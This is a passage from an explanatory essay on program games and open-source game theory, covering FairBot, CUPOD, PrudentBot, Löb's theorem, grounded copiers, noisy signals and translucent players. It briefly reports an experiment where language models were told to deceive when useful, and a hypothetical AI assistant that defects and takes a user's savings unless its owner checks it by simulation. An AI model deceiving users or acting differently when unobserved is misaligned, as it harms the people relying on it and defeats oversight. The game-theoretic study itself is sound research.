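2. That is why player 1 always gains $1 by defecting.
3. In a program game, player 2's action can change when player 1 submits a different program.
4. So cooperation in a program game says nothing about whether to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

This argument is hard to avoid because the program game has different strategies from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection dominates cooperation in the original game, but always defecting doesn't dominate the copy-checker in the program game.

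LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Binmore suggested in 1987 that a game could begin with an exchange of Gödel numbers, but still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. These positions are compatible if the exchange creates a new game.

Howard thought MIRROR clarified Anatol Rapoport's old argument that two equally rational players in the same position must choose alike and should therefore both cooperate. Binmore calls this argument the Symmetry Fallacy, and the program game gives it little support, because likeness alone doesn't secure cooperation. Two programs that always defect are perfectly alike and get $1 each. Copy-checkers do better because they cooperate only with a matching program, so a player who switches to another program loses the other's cooperation.

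In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) also rejects the idea that people reliably signal their dispositions, which game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He remarks that newspapers are full of successful deceit. A program game rules out such deceit by requiring the computer to run the same text that the opponent reads. Without that guarantee, player 1 could display the copy-checker, run a program that defects, and collect $11. Player 2 could do the same, and both would be back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether a real situation resembles a program game therefore depends on whether something, such as a shared computer or a court, makes players act as they have shown they will.

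*Decision Theories* granted the difference but likened it to that between one-shot and repeated play. The comparison holds up well. In a repeated game, players can respond to a defection in later rounds, and the folk theorems show that patient players can then support any feasible and individually rational payoffs. Kalai and colleagues note that their devices support the same set. The main difference is that a program can punish a deviation in the same round. Few people would call the repeated game ill posed, or think that cooperation in it refutes the case for defecting in a single round.

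The comparison also counts against the commenter's claim that the likeness is superficial. The base game's payoff table determines both the threat points and the feasible payoffs, so any analysis of what programs can enforce has to start from it.

In the program game, the players are the programmers, and their moves are the programs they submit. Reading code happens inside the game, when one program responds to another's text. How a programmer chose that text is outside the game, and the opponent's program has no access to it. If one programmer picks the copy-checker after a month of proofs and another picks it by tossing a coin, both get the same payoff against the same opponent. The program game therefore passes the test from the causal graphs, with the submitted text in place of player 1's action. It meets the commenter's demand that others observe a player's decision mechanism only indirectly.

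### What if the designers can read each other?

The commenter conceded that the problem would return at the level of the programmers if they could read each other's minds. Whether it would return depends on what they read and when they read it.

Suppose designer 2 sees designer 1's finished program before submitting one. This order of moves prevents circularity but gives designer 1 a large advantage. Designer 1 can submit a program that checks whether the other program's text is identical to its own. If the texts match, the program cooperates with probability 0.11 as player 1 and with certainty as player 2. Otherwise it defects. Designer 2 gets $1.10 by copying the program and at most $1 by submitting anything else, so designer 2 copies it and designer 1 gets $10.89. Inspection also solves the problem of matching texts, since designer 2 can copy the program exactly.

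Now suppose each designer can respond to the other's choice while it is still being made. Designer 1 plans to submit the same program as designer 2, and designer 2 plans to submit a different program from designer 1. No pair of programs fits both plans. This is the same conflict as the one between the player who matches and the player who does the opposite, but over programs instead of actions.

One could repair this game as before, by having each designer submit a finished program that reads the other designer's program and then writes a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the language guarantees that the submitted programs halt and output a valid program, every pair of submissions has one result and the new game is well posed. Its players are whoever chooses the program-writing programs.

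This extra level doesn't let the players reach any new payoffs in equilibrium. Their payoffs still come from the same table, and each can still secure $1 by submitting a text that leads to unconditional defection. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that the first level already allows every payoff pair within those limits (in the standing example, even those that need a shared coin). The extra level can still change who moves first or which agreement the players find.

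Adding a level therefore helps when it replaces choices that depend on each other with texts that are complete before anything reads them. It merely postpones the problem if the people choosing those texts can respond to each other's unfinished choices. And if every choice depended on one at a higher level, with no highest level, there would be no first choice from which to work out the rest, as in the countdown with no first number.

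The regress can stop at any level where the players complete their choices without waiting for each other, and the rules don't have to keep them from knowing each other's thinking. Nigel Howard's metagames left open which level the players would play at, but in a program game the situation being modelled determines it. If two firms submit sealed programs, the level is fixed when they seal them. Each firm may have guessed a good deal about the other's engineers, perhaps correctly, but once the programs are sealed, neither can change in response to what the other firm thinks later.

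## How do programs that analyse each other reach a definite result?

To cooperate with strangers, a program needs to do more than recognise its own copies. It has to work out what a stranger's program will do, and the obvious method is to run it. Call the following program the copier:

```
def copier(opponent):
    return opponent(copier)
```

Here `opponent(copier)` is the action the opponent takes after reading the copier's text. When two copiers play each other, neither ever produces an action, because each keeps running the other.

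Their cell in the game's table is therefore empty, which violates the existence condition (A2). Two players who each match the other's action have two consistent results, but these programs have none because a computer carries out their instructions, which never end here, rather than looking for a pair of actions that fits both programs.

### Time limits and default actions

A time limit with a default action gives every pair of programs a result, but some of those results depend on the default. Two programs that copy each other's action get $10 each if the default is to cooperate and $1 each if it is to defect.

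A program can exploit a default of cooperation by idling until its time has almost run out and then defecting. A copier has to run that whole program as well as its own instructions, so it exceeds the time limit and cooperates by default, and the slow program gets $11. If the default is defection, the slow program gets only $1, but two copiers playing each other also get only $1 each.

Programs can also include their own limits on calculation and their own fallback actions. Critch and colleagues study a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Suppose it meets a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD finds no proof, cooperates and gets $0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof, defects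 and gets $1.

### Searching for a proof

A proof can establish what a program will do without running it, so it offers a way around the endless simulation. LaVictoire and colleagues define a program called FairBot:

*Cooperate if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with this program. Otherwise, defect.*

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so it can also prove things about programs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

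Two copies of a FairBot that limits the length of proofs will cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. This result is not obvious, because each copy's choice seems to depend on the other choosing first. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do. After a few minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

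The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof". Löb's theorem says:

If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

If a system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. Suppose two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages, meet. Let A be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B be "program 2 cooperates with program 1".

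1. Program 2 cooperates if A has a proof, and program 1 cooperates if B has a proof. So □A → B and □B → A.
2. If both statements have proofs, both are therefore true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

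Both searches therefore succeed, and each player gets $10. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft of 2012.

The proof of Löb's theorem starts from the assumption that the system proves □P → P, meaning that if P has a proof, then P is true. It then uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, then P." A sentence can refer to itself just as a contract can mention its own number.

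1. If Ψ has a proof, the system can prove both Ψ and the fact that Ψ has a proof. Together these give P, so P has a proof too.
2. Since □P → P, it follows that if Ψ has a proof, then P is true.
3. That is exactly what Ψ says, so steps 1 and 2 are a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, P is true by step 2, and the system has now proved it.

Löb's theorem can also lead to defection. A proof that two CUPODs defect against each other would make them defect, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and each gets $1. CUPOD cooperates by default and FairBot defects by default, yet FairBot is the one that cooperates with its own copy, because the outcome depends on which action requires a proof.

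Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled this with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other. In their proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs' proof searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

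Here are the payoffs when both programs allow long enough proofs:

| Player 1's program | Always cooperate | Always defect | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $10, $10 | $0, $11 | $10, $10 | $10, $10 |
| Always defect | $11, $0 | $1, $1 | $1, $1 | $1, $1 |
| FairBot | $10, $10 | $1, $1 | $10, $10 | $11, $0 |
| CUPOD | $10, $10 | $1, $1 | $0, $11 | $1, $1 |

### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

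FairBot gets $10 from a program that always cooperates, although it could safely take $11. LaVictoire and colleagues' PrudentBot takes the extra dollar. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic, with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

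PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot. It resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, except that Danielson's programs did not reach a result against some opponents. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators. LaVictoire and colleagues defend this with the example of a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, though nobody thinks the host should reciprocate by infecting friends.

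The extra axiom is needed to prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects. FairBot defects in this case because Peano arithmetic contains no proof that the other program cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one. Showing that no such proof exists therefore requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which can't be proved within Peano arithmetic itself.

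### Proofs of limited length

As defined so far, FairBot and PrudentBot are not computer programs, because no computer can search through infinitely many proofs and report that none works. Each match still has a definite result, since a proof either exists or doesn't. LaVictoire and colleagues expected versions with limited proof lengths to behave the same way. But according to a 2021 update to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper on the same programs, nobody had yet proved this in general for that paper's results.

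For FairBot, Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, had already provided the main tool. Let FairBot(k) search only for proofs of up to k characters, so that it always halts. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. A simple case of Critch's theorem says:

If the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k above some number, then it proves p(k) for all k above some possibly larger number.

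For FairBot(k), p(k) is the statement that the program cooperates with a copy of itself. A single proof covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits, so for large k the resulting proof fits within the limit and both searches find it. If k is very small, no proof fits and both programs defect. Critch also shows that the two programs still cooperate if they are written differently and have different limits, as long as both limits are high enough.

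Searching through every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second.

PrudentBot's proof search is harder to limit, because it may need a proof that another program's search failed, and such a proof can be longer than the limit allows. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within k characters, that it defects against its own copy. If it found the proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So no such proof exists, the search fails, and the program defects. The failure of the search also has no proof within k characters, because the defection would follow from it.

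Duclaux and colleagues constructed a PrudentBot that limits both of its searches to k characters. Every match it plays has a definite result, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with itself or with FairBot. It does if the necessary proof fits within the limit, which depends on an open question about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no short contradictions. The payoff in the table is either $10 each or $1 each, so the game is well posed even though the entry is unknown.

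It's easy to make mistakes in this area. Critch and colleagues set their readers an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Their answer was that the program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against everyone. A proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" statement, because "I cooperate" would be false. So the program would defect if such a proof existed, and Löb's theorem then guarantees that one does. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results by computer, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by language models.

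### Simulation with a random stop

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, offers a much simpler repair. The copier only needs some chance of stopping:

```
def grounded_copier(opponent):
    with probability ε: return "C"
    otherwise:          return opponent(grounded_copier)
```

When two grounded copiers meet, each run either cooperates immediately, with probability ε, or starts another run and copies its result. The chance of needing more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ε is 0.1, a program needs 10 runs on average, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 1 in 38,000. The runs therefore end with probability 1, and because the last one cooperates, both programs do too.

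The stop could never come, but the probability of this is zero. The rules still technically need a default action for that case, but here the default does not affect anyone's expected payoff.

Oesterheld compares the grounded copier to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The grounded copier does something similar with simulated rounds.

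Suppose player 2 submits a grounded copier in the standing example, and player 1 submits a program that cooperates with it with probability p. Player 1's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real match, so it can't behave well only when simulated. Player 2's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and player 1 can expect

10[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 10ε + (9 − 10ε)p dollars.

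If ε is below 0.9, player 1's expected payoff increases with p, so player 1 does best to cooperate for certain and get $10. If ε is exactly 0.9, every p gives $10. If ε is higher, player 1 does better by defecting, which earns $10.50 on average when ε = 0.95. Two grounded copiers are therefore in equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 0.9. If the default action is to defect, never halting doesn't help player 1 either. Player 2's program then halts and cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise runs forever and defects by default, so player 1 gets the same 1 + 10ε dollars as an ordinary defector.

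A small ε makes the program slower, while a large one gives more away to defectors. With ε = 0.1, a grounded copier averages 90 cents against a program that always defects, and the defector averages $2. FairBot would get $1 against the same defector. But the grounded copier doesn't have to prove anything about its opponent, and finding a proof might be hopeless if the opponent is a large neural network.

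Programs from the two approaches can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot and a grounded copier cooperate. If there is a proof that the grounded copier cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and then the grounded copier does too, whether it stops or copies. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. PrudentBot also cooperates with a grounded copier if PrudentBot's second condition tolerates an opponent that cooperates with a defector with probability ε. Copy-checkers defect against all of these programs.

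### Which payoffs can simulation support?

With three players, the grounded copier may never finish running. If each run simulates each of its two opponents with probability 1 − ε, then with ε = 0.1 it starts 1.8 new runs on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this by having each program first draw a random depth. A program at depth zero acts at once. At any greater depth, it simulates all the programs at smaller depths and then responds to what they did. The simulations can't go deeper than the first draw, so they end.

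Which payoffs such programs can support depends on whether they have access to the same random numbers:

- **With shared random numbers**, they can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their threat point, including payoffs that require a shared coin.
- **Without shared random numbers**, they can still support all such payoffs that players can produce by randomising separately, provided that each player's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each player's action. The standing example has this form, so even the lopsided split of $1.10 and $10.89 is possible.

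In other games, programs without shared random numbers can fall short of what copy-checking achieves. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Pirate 1 or pirate 2 will be deterred from defecting only if both of the other pirates would respond by hiring lawyers. Copy-checking programs can enforce cooperation because any change in the text of one pirate's program can make both of the others hire lawyers.

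Programs that learn about their opponents only by simulating them can't always deter defection. A simulation shows only what an opponent does at smaller depths, so a pirate's program can behave well at small depths and defect at large ones. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose it defects at depth t and beyond. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. Pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1 and beyond. To deter that, pirate 1's program would have to reach depth t + 2 at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of t. Cooper and colleagues prove that no choice of random depths avoids the problem.

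Their model doesn't quite pass the checklist for well-posed games. It leaves the outcome undefined if programs fail to halt, and its equilibrium test covers only alternative programs that halt against the other players' programs. The programs a player may switch to therefore depend on what the opponents submit. Assigning a default action to programs that don't halt would define every outcome, but in some games a player might then benefit from submitting a program that never halts.

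### When the players have opposed interests

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs can predict cooperation and be right. In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the pennies match and player 2 wins if they don't. Two deterministic programs can't both predict the other's action correctly and play the winning reply, because player 1's action would have to be both the same as player 2's and different from it. If both programs play the winning reply to whatever they predict, at least one must predict wrongly or fail to reach a prediction, however fast their computers are.

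Consider what happens if both search for proofs of any length:

- Program 1 plays heads if it can prove that program 2 plays heads. Otherwise, it plays tails.
- Program 2 plays tails if it can prove that program 1 plays heads. Otherwise, it plays heads.

If program 1 found its proof, it would play heads. Program 2 could then prove this and would play tails, so program 1's proof would be wrong. Program 1 therefore finds no proof and plays tails. Program 2 finds no proof either, since program 1 doesn't play heads, so it plays heads and wins. If program 1 instead played tails when it could prove that program 2 plays tails, and heads otherwise, both searches would fail again by similar reasoning. Both programs would then play heads, and player 1 would win. The match has a definite result in both cases, determined by what each program does when its search fails.

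With a random stop, neither side has a large advantage. Suppose program 1 is a grounded copier that plays heads when it stops, and program 2 simulates program 1 and plays the opposite. If ε is 0.1, program 1 plays heads about 53% of the time and program 2 about 47%. As ε gets smaller, both approach 50%, which is the equilibrium of matching pennies. Each program can simulate the other, but the simulation uses fresh random numbers, so its result can differ from the other's actual move.

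### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write Python programs that could read each other. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models then saw the results and their opponent's program, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. Some models had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. The first programs examined their opponent's code the most. Later programs did so much less and were simpler, often ending up as variants of tit for tat. But the models kept responding to their opponent's previous program when writing the next one, so they took over much of the code-reading from the programs. Because the base game was repeated, the programs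 could sustain cooperation without reading any code, and the experiment doesn't show whether models would invent something like FairBot for a single round.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested how well models can read strategic code. They gave models 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names, and 84.2% when every name was scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

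## What if an opponent sees the decision procedure only imperfectly?

In a program game, each program reads the other's exact text. Real observers usually have weaker evidence, such as a leaked memo or a nervous expression. Game theorists model such evidence as a signal, a random message whose probabilities depend on the players' choices.

Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, apply this idea to signals about the players' plans. Each player i commits to a code of conduct rᵢ, which specifies an action for every signal that player i might receive. (It also states how the other player should act, so that players in different roles can follow the same code.) With two players, the expected payoff of player i is

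Uᵢ(r) = Σ π(y | r) × uᵢ(r₁(y₁), r₂(y₂)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of signals y = (y₁, y₂), and π(y | r) is the probability of that pair when the players have chosen the codes r.

This game is well posed as long as π is fixed in advance for every profile of codes, including the unlikely ones. The codes determine the probabilities of the signals, a random draw selects the signals, and each code then maps its player's signal to an action. The counting argument against unrestricted inspection games doesn't apply, because a code responds to signals rather than to other codes. With two signals and two actions, a player can respond in only four ways, and the game can include all of them.

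The same economists call this an "indirect connection between commitment and observation" in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication* (Block and Levine, 2016). This connection is close to what the commenter on the 2012 tournament asked for, yet the economists' model includes Tennenholtz's program game as a special case.

Adding noise to a signal doesn't make a game well-posed if the signal is about something that isn't settled yet. Suppose each player receives a report of the other's action before acting, and each report is supposed to be right 90% of the time, whatever the other player does. Player 1 copies the reported action, and player 2 does the opposite. Player 1's rule implies that the two actions agree 90% of the time, while player 2's rule implies that they agree 10% of the time. No probabilities satisfy both, so this strategy profile has no outcome. Reports about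 finished programs can't conflict this way.

### A copy-checker with poor eyesight

This illustration is based on the standing example and is not a published result. Each program receives a signal, "same" or "different", about whether the other program is a copy of it. Each signal is correct with probability q, independently of the other. The noisy copy-checker cooperates if its signal is "same" and defects otherwise.

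If both players submit the copy-checker, each program cooperates with probability q. A player gets $10 when the other program cooperates and $1 when their own defects, which makes 10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q dollars on average. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, the copy-checker misclassifies it as a copy with probability 1 − q, so the defecting player gets 10(1 − q) + 1 = 11 − 10q dollars on average. No other deviation does better, because the copy-checker cooperates with every non-copy with the same probability.

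Two noisy copy-checkers are therefore in equilibrium when 1 + 9q ≥ 11 − 10q, or when q is at least 10/19 (about 0.53). A signal slightly better than a coin toss is enough to make conditional cooperation stable, although it doesn't produce much cooperation. Each player gets about $5.74 at q = 10/19 and $9.10 at q = 0.9, where a defector would get $2.

Block and Levine analyse a close relative of this game, with different payoffs and a separate probability for each kind of error. Let p be the probability of a false alarm between copies, and let q now be the probability of detecting a non-copy. With the payoffs of the standing example, their calculation gives the condition q ≥ 1/10 + 9p/10. If there are no false alarms, a 10% chance of catching a defector is enough. If one signal in five between copies is a false alarm, the chance has to be at least 28%. (Setting p = 1 − q gives 10/19 again.)

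Repeating the game makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose there are no false alarms, and players who receive "same" cooperate until the other player defects. A deviator then does best to cooperate until the last round and then defect. To sustain cooperation over T rounds, with T at least 2, the chance of detection only has to be 1/(9T + 2), which is about 1% for ten rounds.

In these models, players can ignore the signals they receive but can't stop giving off their own. Kalai and colleagues' neutral devices, by contrast, let a player avoid being read.

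In larger groups, some players may not observe others at all. Block and Levine show that if players can make public announcements, it is enough for at least two others to observe each player. With only one observer, a deviator could accuse that observer of deviating, and the other players wouldn't know whom to punish.

### Does a commitment survive a little noise?

An older debate concerns a leader who moves first and a follower who sees a noisy signal of the leader's move. Even a tiny amount of noise seems able to destroy the value of being observed. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through the standard example, by the economist Kyle Bagwell. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

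| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays X | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays Y | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

For any given move by the follower, the leader does better with Y, and the follower does best by matching the leader. If they move simultaneously, both play Y and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader can play X and get 5, because the follower will match it.

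Now suppose the follower's signal is wrong 1% of the time. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower is already certain what the leader has done, so the follower dismisses any surprising signal as noise. But then the leader does better by playing Y, so the only pure-strategy equilibrium is the one from the simultaneous game. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

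Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this depends on ignoring mixed strategies. In the example with 1% noise, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays X 99% of the time. The follower plays X after an X signal and randomises after a Y signal, playing X about 49% of the time. The follower is willing to randomise because a Y signal is equally likely to be an error after the leader played X or a correct report of Y. The leader gets about 4.99, almost as much as without noise. According to Turocy, an equilibrium of this type exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

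Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) that, for generic payoffs, a game with small noise always has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one of the credible outcomes of the noise-free game. But this result doesn't establish which equilibrium people will reach. Schlag reports in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* that almost all of the evolutionary and learning processes studied allow the outcome without a leader's advantage, and that they often select only that outcome.

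Bagwell's prediction did poorly in a laboratory experiment once the players had some experience. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the committing move in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14.

The noisy copy-checker avoids Bagwell's problem without randomising its strategy. In its equilibrium, too, each player is sure what the other has submitted, so neither learns anything new from the signal. But a program that ignored the signal would be a different program, and the opponent might detect the difference. In Bagwell's game nobody observes the follower's plan, so the follower can ignore the signal without consequences. Both games are well posed whatever equilibrium the players reach, because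 the error rates are part of the rules.

### Players who fear that a change of plan will show

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) describe two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued brings a large penalty, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision might leak. If each firm expects that a plan to sue could leak and provoke a lawsuit in return, both may prefer not to sue.

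Halpern and Pass call such players translucent. The ordinary test of a strategy s holds the player's belief μ about the others fixed while the player considers an alternative s′:

u(s, μ) ≥ u(s′, μ) for every s′.

For translucent players, the belief can change along with the strategy:

u(s, μ) ≥ u(s′, μ[s→s′]) for every s′,

where μ[s→s′] is what the player thinks the others would do if the player switched from s to s′.

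In the standing example, suppose player 1 intends to cooperate and expects player 2 to do the same. Player 1 also thinks that if she switched to defection, player 2 would notice with probability α and defect too. Defecting is then worth 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α dollars, compared with 10 dollars for cooperating, so player 1 should cooperate if α is at least 10%. This matches the threshold for detecting defectors without false alarms. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) add a probability β that the other player was already going to cooperate. Cooperating is then strictly better if αβ > 1/10, so a player who expects cooperation only half of the time needs α to be above 20%.

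Translucency changes the comparison that defines an equilibrium but not the payoffs. When both players are cooperating, an ordinary player who considers defecting compares $10 with $11, because the other player's cooperation stays fixed. A fully translucent player compares $10 with $1, because the other player would detect the switch and defect too. Each player still ends up with one actual strategy, so the base game remains as well posed as before.

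But the model has to specify where a switch would lead. Halpern and Pass use a function that takes the current state of the world and a player's switch, and returns the state after everyone has finished reacting. This function always returns a state, even when the reactions would never settle, as when one player matches the other and the other does the opposite. In that case the modeller has supplied the result, much as Bastianello and Ismail did with their convention.

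With no restriction on these beliefs, a strategy is irrational only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperation in the standing example passes this test, since it can earn $10 and defection can earn as little as $1. The test does rule out some strategies. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 3. Both get the smaller number in dollars, and whoever named the larger gets an extra 50 cents. Naming 1 earns exactly $1, while any higher number earns at least $1.50. Once both players rule out 1, naming 2 earns exactly $2 and naming 3 earns at least $2.50, so both name 3.

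Halpern and Pass considered putting the leaks into the game tree but found this hard, because the modeller would need to specify the probability of every leak and how players respond to it, and those responses might leak in turn. It would also be unclear what a player "intends" to do if the player may still revise the plan. These difficulties don't make the game ill posed, though. If the leaks come in a definite order and the players have a deadline for their final choice, the result is an ordinary game tree.

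A player may also be wrong to believe that their decision leaks. Capraro and Halpern use translucency to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where their opponents cannot notice a change of plan. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, and cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies.

### Paying to look

Observation can also be a move in the game. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, let player 1 pay a cost c to learn what player 2 will do and then respond as well as possible. This adds one row to the payoff table:

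u₁(simulate, b) = max over a of u₁(a, b) − c,

where a and b are the actions of players 1 and 2. Only one player looks, so there is no circularity. One gap remains if player 1 has two equally good replies that give player 2 different payoffs. The table then needs a rule for breaking ties, which the model includes.

In the paper's example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and Bobble gets $150,000. If she walks away, nobody gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble would very probably defect, so Alice walks away.

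Now Bobble shares enough source code for Alice to simulate the assistant and find out what it will do, at a cost of $7,000. The assistant can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or at least can't react to it. In one equilibrium, the assistant defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. Simulating saves her $100,000 in 7% of cases, an average of $7,000, which equals its cost. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, the same as cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists.

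Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation becomes cheaper, because her behaviour has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the cost of simulation doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. At a cost of $3,500, she still simulates five times in six, but Bobble's assistant defects only 3.5% of the time.

This kind of simulation is useless in the running example, because player 1's best reply is to defect whatever the simulation shows. The copy-checker works because it commits its player to rewarding cooperation, while Alice's simulation only informs her choice.

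Being able to see an opponent's move or procedure can even hurt the observer. In Bagwell's table, the follower gets 4 if the leader's move is hidden and 2 if it is visible. Kovařík and colleagues also find games in which simulation harms both players, because their cooperation depends on the simulated player having some privacy.

A small cost of observing the leader can have the same effect as a little noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an exception. Contests in which the follower can buy a more or less precise signal have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

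### Showing one thing and hiding another

A partial view can also show some facts accurately and leave out others. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If country 1 believes a strong army is unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 rejects, and they fight. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 2 therefore keeps them out, and the war happens even though full disclosure was possible.

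Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses private information only to players who have submitted suitable devices. Country 2's device could admit inspectors only if country 1's device commits it to a peaceful settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. As in Kalai and colleagues' model, each device responds to the other devices and not to what they disclose, so two devices can't wait for each other to disclose first. With such devices and a shared source of random numbers, the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure if the others punished that player without disclosing their own private information.

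### Spies in both governments

Halpern and Pass remark that it may benefit two countries to spy on each other, which recalls the cold war comparison beneath *Decision Theories*. The comparison is a good one, but it matters what the spies report on:

- **Standing orders.** A written instruction to retaliate if attacked is much like source code. It exists before a spy photographs it, so a modeller can state how likely the spy is to read it correctly.
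- **Habits and personalities.** A spy who knows that the defence minister always wins arguments has weaker evidence about the procedure, but it can still be a signal.
- **Forged documents.** A government may plant false plans. This is no obstacle if forging them is part of its strategy, because π can then assign different probabilities to honest and deceptive strategies.
- **Tonight's decision.** Suppose each cabinet will decide only after hearing what the other has decided. Neither decision exists yet, and no fixed accuracy for the spies' reports is consistent with every way the cabinets might respond. The spies can report the discussion so far, but not its conclusion.

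One-way spying avoids the last problem. Capraro and Halpern mention Solan and Yariv's "games with espionage", in which one player can buy noisy information about the other's planned move before acting.

For the first three kinds of fact, "observed only indirectly" is a matter of degree. With the noisy copy-checker, for example, switching from the copy-checker to another program lowers the opponent's probability of cooperating from q to 1 − q. The size of this drop, 2q − 1, measures the strength of the arrow that inspection adds to the causal graph. It ranges from 0 when q is one half to 1 when q is 1.

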